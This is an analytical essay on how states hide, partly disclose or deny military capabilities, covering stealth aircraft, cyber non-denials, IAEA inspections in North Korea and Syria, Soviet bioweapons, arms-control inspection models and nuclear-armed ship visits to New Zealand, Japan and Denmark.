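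American stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, moved from secrecy to acknowledgment in stages. Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the government had funded work on such a plane, so the Soviets learned of the idea within a year of the first studies. From 1977 Lockheed flew test aircraft that proved virtually undetectable, even by real Soviet radars. On 22 August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but the Pentagon did not disclose that the Air Force was acquiring a stealth fighter, the F-117.

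The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon didn't unveil it until 10 November 1988. In the meantime, newspapers printed drawings of what it might look like, and a toy company sold a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the real aircraft. The government had acknowledged stealth technology but not the plane, and could leave the wrong guesses uncorrected.

After French intelligence obtained a dossier on the Western technology Soviet spies were collecting, the United States also appears to have fed the Soviets false information about how stealth worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found that the Soviets had learned enough to anticipate the threat, but found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year.

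Partial disclosure therefore seems to have worked for several years, but the United States had unusually good information about its rival. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985, and his reports helped them judge how far behind the Soviets were. A country without such a source would have to guess how quickly its rival could respond, which Green and Long say is one of the two things it most needs to know.

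Officials considered domestic politics, as well as deterrence and military advantage, when timing both disclosures. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Jimmy Carter's decision to cancel the B-1. The announcement shocked the stealth programme's managers. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of using the secret for political gain, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft.

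A demonstration can also exaggerate what a weapon can do. In 1983 and 1984 the Pentagon carried out four tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, of an interceptor designed to hit an incoming missile. The test directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three attempts missed by too much. The fourth hit, after they had removed the explosives and illuminated the target to help the interceptor's infrared sensors find it.

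The Defense Department ended the deception for several reasons. The early misses made it hard to present the system as reliable, and if the Soviets discovered the bluff, they might stop believing in American technological superiority. The deception was also hard to manage and could mislead people other than the Soviets. The New York Times alleged in 1993 that it had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin.

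Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's statement about American missile defence as a real threat. But he was describing their reaction to the statement rather than to the test, so his recollection is weak evidence that the deception achieved anything.

### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more hopeful than Green and Long about revealing weapons in a crisis. Their 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a formal model of two states, an aggressor and a defender, that are unsure of each other's strength. They identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational.

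A state might reveal a secret weapon in three situations. In the first, it is much stronger than its rival realises, and it shows the weapon instead of applying direct military pressure. This works only if the rival notices the weapon and revises its estimate of the military balance. In the second, the two sides are roughly equal, but one is taking risks because its leaders think they are already losing. The other reveals a weapon to remind them of the danger and gain time for negotiation. In the third, a state's forces have performed badly in another war, and it shows a new weapon to repair its military reputation. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to do this more than the United States because of Russia's losses in Ukraine.

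The second situation demands a lot of the rival's leaders, who must be reckless enough to gamble but calm enough to reconsider. In the third, the display may backfire, since a rival that knows struggling states show off new weapons could take it as a sign of weakness. Long's objection still applies, because a rival that backs down can use the time to develop a countermeasure. Mahnken doubts that a newly revealed weapon would often outweigh the political motives behind a crisis. The model is more useful for identifying what a government would need to know about its rival than for showing that a revelation would work.

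### Cyber operations

Green and Long's theory implies that states should keep many cyber capabilities very secret, since a rival that learns of one may be able to fix the flaw it exploits with a few lines of code. Once a state uses such a capability, however, the victim may find it. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes clandestine operations, which conceal the act, from covert ones, which conceal its sponsor. After the victim discovers an attack, the attacker can conceal only that it was responsible.

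The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and Microsoft patched the Windows flaws it used. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Much of its military value had gone by the time anyone asked them about it, but the two governments could still gain a reputation for being able to build another one.

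*#SorryNotSorry* (2021), an article in the European Journal of International Security, argues that a state suspected of a cyber operation can make rivals think more highly of its cyber capability and resolve by choosing to neither confirm nor deny responsibility. This avoids the risk of escalation that an admission would bring. Accused states typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", a reply that sounds like a denial but isn't one. Refusing to deny can also raise rivals' estimates of what the state's allies can do. If two allies are suspects, as with Stuxnet, outsiders may credit both with skills that only one has.

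The article's evidence that such answers are common fits this argument. But states might also refuse to comment out of legal caution, or because they never discuss intelligence work, so the pattern alone can't show that they are seeking a reputation.

A refusal to comment, whether on a weapons site or an attack, reveals nothing only if the state always refuses. Suppose, with invented figures, that technical evidence leads observers to think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state carried out an attack. Suppose also that the state always refuses to comment when guilty, but when innocent refuses a fifth of the time and otherwise denies responsibility. A refusal then raises the probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. The more strongly a refusal suggests guilt, the closer it comes to an admission. It can still be safer than an admission, because the victim's government can more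 easily ignore it.

Observers can easily draw the wrong conclusion. An attacker may plant clues that implicate an innocent state, which may then be credited with the attack and become the target of any retaliation if it refuses to comment. Observers may also overrate a state whose one successful attack relied on a flaw that its victims have since fixed. Or they may assume that a government that won't admit to an attack fears the consequences and would be reluctant to attack again.

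That last inference matters because deterrence needs more than capability. NDU Press (2025) gives a formula, drawn from Henry Kissinger, that treats deterrence as the product of the power to retaliate, the will to do so and the rival's belief in the threat, so it fails if any of them is zero. A state that won't admit to an attack can seem powerful, but it has trouble telling a rival what conduct would provoke another.

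*A sliding scale of secrecy* describes how some governments now choose to discuss cyberattacks more publicly than before. If states start to claim the operations they carried out and deny the ones they didn't, observers will read more into a refusal to comment, which will make it harder for a government to remain only a suspect.

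## Inspecting for weapons that a state denies having

A government without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, a list of its nuclear material and where it keeps it. It can't decline to comment on its nuclear plants, as a government accused of a cyberattack can. If it has a secret programme, the list is false, so inspectors who suspect one are usually dealing with a denial.

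### Checking the list and looking for what isn't on it

Inspectors check the list by measuring the material, comparing buildings with their plans, and leaving cameras and seals so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits. If some uranium is missing, they know who is responsible for explaining the loss.

An undeclared nuclear plant has no accounts for inspectors to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that to find one, the IAEA relies on its own limited information and on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. The IAEA's standard agreement with member states lets it request a special inspection if it concludes that it can't do its job with the information it has. But such a request amounts to an accusation, and the IAEA made none over suspected undeclared material until 1993.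 Since 1997 it has also offered states an optional Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and makes it politically much easier to ask about a suspect site.

The older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, most notably Iraq's before 1991. According to Baker, the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the record leaves out any programmes that inspectors never found, and states with something to hide are presumably less keen to sign the protocol.

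### How much each clue is worth

The IAEA has long accepted that it can't get absolute proof that a state is complying or cheating, and that it has to draw reasonable inferences instead. An invented example shows how such inferences work. Of 1,000 states, 100 have a hidden weapons programme. Before inspectors learn anything about a particular state, the chance that it is guilty is 10 per cent.

Suppose that 100 states are guilty and 900 are innocent, and that an indicator, such as an odd purchase of pumps, turns up in 60 per cent of the guilty states and 6 per cent of the innocent ones. Then 60 guilty states and 54 innocent ones show the indicator, so a state that shows it has about a 53 per cent chance (60/114) of being guilty. If a second, independent indicator turns up at the same rates, 36 guilty states and about 3 innocent ones will show both.

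| What inspectors know | Guilty states | Innocent states | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One indicator | 60 | 54 | 53% |
| Two independent indicators | 36 | 3 | 92% |
| Only that the state refused an inspection | 90 | 540 | 14% |

The last row assumes that 90 per cent of guilty states and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse an inspection. Innocent states may refuse to protect unrelated military secrets or to avoid setting a precedent. A refusal therefore raises the chance of guilt only from 10 to 14 per cent. If inspections were so routine that only 5 per cent of innocent states refused them, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to 67 per cent.

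The rise to 92 per cent depends on the indicators being independent. If both come from the same defector, or both reflect the same harmless factory, the second adds little evidence. If half of the 54 innocent states with the first indicator also have the second, then 27 innocent states show both, and the chance that a state with both is guilty is only 57 per cent.

Finding nothing is also evidence, but its value depends on how well inspectors looked. If a search would detect nine out of ten hidden programmes and finds nothing, the chance that the state has one falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the search would detect only two out of ten, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The American visits to Dimona were closer to the weaker search.

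### North Korea: a declaration that didn't add up

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign and obtained only about 100 grams.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. If both had come from the same round of separation, their compositions should have matched. The IAEA reported in 1993 that the samples were inconsistent with each other and with the declared history of the fuel. Plutonium can also be roughly dated. One of its isotopes decays into americium, which chemists remove when they purify plutonium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago it was purified.

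David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, said the indicators pointed to much more than 100 grams of plutonium, perhaps enough for one or two weapons. The samples couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, so inspectors needed to find the rest of the waste, which could have come to thousands of cubic metres if the amount was large.

They suspected that two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre held some of it, partly because of American satellite photographs. North Korea had allowed brief visits in September 1992, but that autumn somebody covered one of the sites with earth and landscaped it. In talks that began on 30 November, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked to go back and take samples. In his own account, published by the IAEA, Blix stresses that he was taking up an earlier invitation from a North Korean minister and that this was not yet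 a special inspection.

On 9 February 1993 Blix made the formal request. According to the IAEA, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the two sites. On 25 February the agency's board called on North Korea to cooperate, and on 12 March the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and to accept normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared. Inspectors still couldn't look for anything North Korea had left out of its declaration.

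In 1994 the IAEA tried another method. North Korea was about to unload its reactor, and inspectors could have measured the spent fuel to learn how long it had been inside, and therefore whether any earlier fuel was missing. North Korea unloaded the fuel in a way that made this impossible. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Within months, the inspectors had used samples that North Korea let them take to show that its declaration was wrong. They learned little from the refusal that they didn't already suspect. But the refusal gave the board a clear breach to act on, which a dispute about isotopes did not, and it showed other states that a government could refuse and then bargain over the consequences.

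### Syria: a finding that took fifteen years to confirm

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Over the next seven weeks Syrian crews removed working equipment, then demolished and buried what was left of the building. The IAEA first heard of an alleged reactor there in 2008. It later complained that nobody had told it in time and that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could establish the facts.

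Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. It said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. It added that the area had too little electricity and treated water for a reactor, and that the country had too few specialists. When the IAEA asked for documents and further access, Syria replied that it had no obligation to provide more because the site was military. The agency answered that its agreements contain no exemption for military sites, and offered to arrange visits that would protect military secrets.

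The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compares the evidence with Syria's account of a building that Israel had bombed. The building had about the same dimensions as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and a photograph suggested that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise its shape. Samples from the ground contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely because of their form and how they were spread.

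The plumbing was stronger evidence against Syria's denial. Syria said that the pumps on the nearby Euphrates supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. But before the bombing, the pumps weren't connected to that plant. Their pipes could supply the building, and another pipe led from the building back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would need. After the bombing, Syria removed part of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. The original layout might have had an innocent explanation, but Syria would have had little reason to change it to match its account if that account were true.

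Other clues were weaker. The stainless steel in the samples was suitable for nuclear use but also had other uses, and the graphite particles were too small to test for purity. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. The agency said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration.

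Much of the imagery came from governments, some of which may have wanted the IAEA to reach a particular conclusion. The agency obtained its own radar image of the ruins, which agreed with theirs as far as its resolution allowed. This was sensible because the 92 per cent figure is valid only for independent evidence, and pictures that all come from the accusers aren't independent in that sense.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It couldn't assess three other sites that were allegedly connected with it. In June the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions over the case, and Syria continued to deny all the allegations.

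The first new physical evidence came from samples that President Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take in 2024, months before rebels overthrew it. Shetty (2025) reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* that samples from one of the three related sites contained many processed uranium particles, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide. The new government promised unrestricted access in June 2025. Davenport (2026) reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that the government wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a store of nuclear material it had found.

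Inspectors visited the store in August. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The IAEA's report of 1 September confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel for it at home (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Grossi said that the reactor was almost complete and of a type that produces weapons material very efficiently. He would not say what Assad's government had meant to do with it, because the government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

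The board unanimously closed the case on 9 September (Associated Press (2026), *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past*). The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that Albright founded, says that the full scope of the project and North Korea's part in it are still unknown. Grossi said that he had no instructions to look further into the Korean connection (Zappei and Colborne (2026), *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

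The 2011 judgement about the building was therefore right, and the IAEA reached it after a single visit to a site that Syria had already cleared. But the judgement didn't help the agency find the fuel, which stayed outside its control until a new government pointed it out, and that disclosure did not result from any inspection power.

Bombing ended Syria's reactor project but also buried much of the evidence. In Iran, it has left the size of a declared uranium stock uncertain. Before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. By September 2026 inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed sites, and Murphy reports that nobody could tell them how much of the uranium was left.

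### The Soviet Union: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectorate, and it originally had no provision for states to declare anything. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

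The Soviet Union was a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet government was also setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on germ weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and said so in 1980. But anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who heard it from Soviet doctors in the 1980s.

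Western governments learned much more from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Britain and the United States raised this privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied that it had any other purpose. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

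In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson went to the city with a team that year to find out where the victims had been. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat could easily have killed 66 people, but it was very unlikely to have killed mostly people who were downwind of the compound on a particular day.

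Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and in September it agreed with Britain and the United States on visits to one another's sites. The visits began with civilian sites, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military ones. Foreign inspectors have still not seen the main military laboratories, so they have not been able to check Russia's admission as they have checked Syria's admission that it had chemical weapons.

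The lack of an inspectorate may be only partly to blame for all this. Inspectors with a right of access could have gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979, when the evidence was fresh, and that would probably have mattered. Routine visits might have achieved less, because a plant that makes vaccines has much of the equipment that a germ weapons plant needs. The experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 came away suspicious but without a confession.

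### Why states rarely agree to be inspected

If inspections can settle dangerous doubts, states should want them more often than they do. But inspectors looking for one weapon also see other things, such as where the air defences are or how poorly the army maintains its vehicles. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Baliga and Sjöström, by contrast, assume that inspections are hardly a burden in themselves.

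In their model, one state might arm secretly, and another might respond with an arms race or an attack. A deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second rewards it would save both money. For the deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive (the *transparency requirement*), but it mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack (the *security requirement*).

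Some invented figures, which leave out discounting and a few small terms, show how the two requirements interact. Suppose a deal would save the two sides a combined 20 units. The first state could instead spend 1 unit on a secret programme with a one in ten chance of success, and success would be worth 60 units. The programme's expected value to that state is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 units.

The other side can offer at most the whole saving of 20 for compliance. A state that cheats loses this reward if its programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if monitors catch the programme first. If they catch an unfinished programme with probability *t*, the expected penalty is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This has to be at least 5, so *t* has to be at least 17 per cent. Spies and satellites might achieve that detection rate without inspectors.

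The security requirement limits what inspectors may learn. The first state can always expel them and start arming, which is worth 5 to it, so a deal must give it at least 5 of the 20. That leaves at most 15 for the inspecting state. If inspections revealed enough to make an attack worth 16 more to the inspecting state than having no deal, it would attack. The first state would expect this and refuse to let the inspectors in.

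If a successful weapon were worth 160 instead of 60, both requirements would be harder to meet. Cheating would be worth 15, so monitors would have to catch an unfinished programme 72 per cent of the time. Only 5 units would be left for the inspecting state, so inspectors could reveal much less. A deal is therefore least likely to work for the weapons that states most want to control.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be worst where the forbidden activity is close to other secrets. Plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are large and few, and often stand apart from military bases. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, needs little space, and could happen at any of many bases, so a ban on it would need much more intrusive inspections. A country with a free press and privately owned plants also has less to lose from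 inspectors than a dictatorship whose army guards both the plants and the ruler.

The paper's historical cases mostly fit its argument. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how weak its forces were, while France wouldn't accept limits on arms without them. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and allowed inspections in the few cases where they thought the risk was low. In another case, Iraq feared that inspectors would help to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

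Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on leaders who thought they could win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal only because the inspections on offer are too weak to satisfy them. That seems hasty, since some hawks would reject any deal with an enemy. The three arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem affected large arms races, but it doesn't show that the problem caused all of that spending.

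The model also makes two assumptions that don't fit the cases above. It assumes that monitors sometimes miss a programme but never suspect an innocent state, so in the model Iraq could not have looked guilty after it had disarmed. It also assumes that everyone immediately knows when a state has armed successfully, which leaves out unacknowledged arsenals like Israel's.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a new leader or unrest, can make an agreement between rivals possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Syria opened its sites after such an upheaval, although it was settling an old case rather than making a deal with a rival.

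### Could AI make programmes easier to hide?

Technology may also change the balance between hiding and finding weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this for nuclear programmes. They score the technologies that help a state hide a programme and those that help others find it, starting at 20 and 50 respectively. The hiding score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and precision manufacturing for their own reasons. The finding score rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis.

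In the model, the chance that others detect a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores for finding and hiding. With the main settings, it is about 98 per cent when finding is 10 points ahead and about 12 per cent when hiding is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10 per cent. States start secret programmes at a rate of one every twenty years, but in an "opportunistic" version of the model, that rate can rise fourfold once hiding is far enough ahead.

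The three scenarios differ in how fast the hiding score initially doubles: every 36 months if AI progress is limited, every 25 months if AI is disruptive, and every 7 months if AI is transformative. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. Better detection means three large upgrades in the first six years instead of two small ones.

| AI progress | Usual detection | Better detection | Usual detection, opportunistic states | Better detection, opportunistic states |
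|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these results depend mainly on when the ability to hide a programme overtakes the ability to find one. After that, a new programme has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. In the transformative scenario, hiding overtakes finding after about 13 months. The upgrades delay this only to about 17 months, so they barely help. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that fast, governments would do better to restrict the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

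Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. That caution is warranted, because nobody can measure either score and the rate of secret attempts rests partly on four programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. One of the sensitivity results also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the transformative scenario, but in their equations this cuts the chance of escape only from about 90 to 85 per cent.

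In the slowest scenario, AI levels off at about the ability of a good graduate student, which it has already passed in mathematics and programming. Hiding a nuclear programme has not necessarily become easier at the same pace. Syria's reactor needed a large building and a river to cool it, and would still have needed both with better software. AI could help more with designing the weapon itself, which a state can do in a small laboratory. Inspectors would then have to spend more of their time in laboratories and on military bases, where governments least want them.

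## Nuclear-armed ships in allied ports

A government whose ally wants to send a warship into its harbour has less information than an IAEA inspector. Its officials don't search the ship, and if the ship is American, the crew isn't allowed to tell them whether it carries nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, many American ships carried nuclear weapons into foreign ports, including carriers, destroyers, attack submarines and even supply ships, as Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists recounts in *Declassified*. Some of those ports belonged to allies that had banned the weapons.

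### What American officials may say

The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) prescribes the reply to questions about a particular ship: "We do not discuss the presence or absence of nuclear weapons aboard specific ships". Officials must give a similar reply about bases and other locations, "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious", since refusing to answer gives nothing away only if they do it every time. The guidance gives three reasons for the policy: it keeps useful information from enemies, strengthens deterrence and protects the weapons from saboteurs and terrorists. There are exceptions for accidents, and when one happens abroad, officials may publicly confirm that a weapon is present if the host government agrees.

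Kristensen (2012) gives a less flattering history in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*. He says the policy began in the 1950s to cope with anti-nuclear demonstrations during port visits in Europe, and that its main purpose was always to get American ships into foreign ports whatever the host's rules. Kristensen has long criticized the policy, but an American telegram he quotes in *The 1988 National Election* supports his account. In April 1988 Washington told all its diplomatic posts that it "does not provide assurances, explicitly or implicitly, that it complies with anti-nuclear policies" of host countries.

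The American refusal to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons made sense on its own terms. If the United States had promised to respect a country's ban, docking there would have revealed that a ship carried none. But the refusal left an ally with a ban in an awkward position. It could turn ships away, ask whether they carried nuclear weapons and get no answer, or let them in and assume they did not.

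### New Zealand turns a ship away

New Zealand elected a Labour government in 1984 that had campaigned to keep nuclear weapons out. When the United States wanted to send a ship early in 1985, the government asked for one that could not carry nuclear weapons. Washington proposed the USS Buchanan, a destroyer equipped to fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets. New Zealand refused the ship because it was potentially capable of carrying nuclear weapons, according to *Aotearoa-New Zealand's Nuclear Prohibition Law*.

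Many accounts, including The Straits Times' *New Zealand Prime Minister Luxon vows to keep nuclear-free stance*, say that New Zealand refused entry because Washington would neither confirm nor deny what was on board. Kristensen calls it a widespread misperception that New Zealand demanded an answer. The government meant to decide for itself whether a ship carried nuclear weapons and announce its decision. Washington couldn't accept the announcement, because neither confirming nor denying works in an ally's port only if the host also keeps quiet about what it knows.

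The United States responded by suspending its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the defence treaty that also includes Australia. It cut back intelligence sharing and barred New Zealand's warships from American military and coast guard bases in the region. The response to one cancelled visit was severe because the United States was thinking about its other allies. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, wrote in the New York Times that unless the United States was firm with them over ship visits, "one will run away and then the next".

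### Deciding without an answer

Parliament put the policy into law in June 1987. Section 9 of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (NZLII) allows the prime minister to approve a foreign warship's entry only if "satisfied" that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device when it arrives. The prime minister must consider all relevant information and advice available, including advice on the country's strategic and security interests. A separate section bans nuclear-powered ships outright.

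*OIA 29962* (2025), a release of official papers by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, includes the briefing for a visit to Auckland by the French frigate Vendémiaire in November 2024.

1. The visiting government applies. Under the ministry's *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026), it sends a diplomatic note and a form six weeks ahead. The rules ask whether the ship will fly aircraft or launch drones during the visit, and they mention no declaration about nuclear weapons.
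2. Officials look up the ship. For the Vendémiaire they used *Janes Fighting Ships*, a commercial reference book, and noted its guns, its surface-to-air missiles and its four diesel engines. They also checked that neither type of helicopter it can carry is designed for nuclear weapons.
3. They look up where the owner keeps its nuclear weapons. The briefing cites a yearbook chapter, of which Kristensen is an author, to show that France puts them on four submarines and on certain aircraft, some of which fly from its one aircraft carrier. French ships stationed in the Pacific are not equipped for them.
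4. They consider the purpose of the visit, earlier visits and New Zealand's own interests. The Vendémiaire was making a routine call and had last come in 2023.
5. They write a conclusion and send it to the foreign minister, who refers it to the prime minister with a draft certificate. By signing, the prime minister certifies that he is satisfied that the ship is neither nuclear-powered nor nuclear-armed.

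The published briefing contains no assurance from France about the ship's weapons, although the ministry blacked out some passages. The prime minister can approve whole categories of military aircraft for a year at a time.

The Act doesn't say how sure the prime minister has to be. In practice officials mostly consider what a ship *can* carry, which outsiders can find out, and what its owner usually puts on ships of that kind. This makes the procedure workable, but strict when many ships are capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Suppose six of ten visiting warships can carry them and three of those six do. A host that judges by capability alone will turn away all six, including the three that comply with its law. The Buchanan may have had no nuclear weapons aboard when it was turned away.

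The procedure also reveals less than Washington feared. A rival navy learns little from New Zealand's approval of a frigate that it couldn't have learned from *Janes*. New Zealand's decisions would have revealed much more if it had approved some nuclear-capable ships and refused others.

### Japan: a ban and a tacit agreement

Japan's three non-nuclear principles are that it will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Its security treaty arrangements with the United States, revised in 1960, also required the two governments to consult before the Americans "introduced" nuclear weapons. Like Israel's pledge, this requirement depended heavily on what "introduced" covered.

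For decades, Japanese governments led by the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) denied having any secret agreement about nuclear-armed ships in Japan's ports. American documents contradicted them. In 2000 the leader of the Japanese Communist Party published a "Record of Discussion" that Japan's foreign minister and the American ambassador had signed in 1960, but the denials continued. *Nuclear Noh Drama* (Tanaka and Wampler, 2023) reports that several former senior diplomats came forward as the LDP headed for defeat in 2009 and said the secret deals were real.

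The new government appointed an expert panel, which reported on 9 March 2010. It found that the two countries had "tacitly agreed" that port calls and transit by nuclear-armed ships did not count as introduction and so required no consultation (The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010)). The panel also called earlier governments' statements about this "dishonest", according to The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*.

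According to Japan Press Weekly's *Government reports on Japan-U.S secret pacts* (2010), the panel found no explicit agreement on port calls. The Japanese Communist Party (2010) called this finding the report's biggest flaw, because the party considered the Record of Discussion to be such an agreement. The distinction matters to historians and lawyers, but it would have made little difference to residents of Japanese ports, since either kind of agreement let the ships in while the government said that nuclear weapons were banned.

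The secrecy also damaged the government's records. Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the foreign ministry's treaties bureau, told parliament that he had put 58 documents on the matter into five red boxes and passed them to his successor. The panel found that many key documents were missing and regretted that accounts of Japan's diplomatic history had come mainly from other countries' archives, according to Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (2010).

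### Denmark: an answer that left room

In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Denmark's prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether his government wanted to be told before the United States put nuclear weapons in Greenland, then under Danish rule. The Americans believed a 1951 defence agreement already gave them the right to store weapons at Thule, their air base in Greenland. According to a State Department (1968) telegram that records the exchange, Hansen replied within days.

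Hansen did not explicitly agree, but he raised no Danish objection, and a later Danish report concluded that this amounted to tacit approval (*Denmark's Thulegate*). On 2 December he told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil, according to the Office of the Historian's *Informal Record of Remarks*. The first weapons reached Thule about two months later, in February 1958.

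On 21 January 1968 an American B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule. Danish officials protested that their country banned such weapons, and Washington reminded them of Hansen's written reply. By then neither the State Department nor its embassy in Copenhagen could find a copy of it. The two governments negotiated for four months and reached a new agreement, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes.

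The crash therefore exposed the understanding to Danish officials, but the public didn't learn of it until 1995. That summer the foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, assured reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. A few days later, the United States told him in a letter that they had been there twice. According to *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*, Washington intended to continue neither confirming nor denying this if the letter leaked. Petersen may well have believed what he told the reporters, because an understanding that is kept quiet can mislead later ministers as well as voters.

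More documents on the affair came out in June 2025. The Sri Lanka Guardian (2025) called Hansen's reply a secret "green light". That fairly describes its effect, though Hansen had carefully avoided giving explicit approval.

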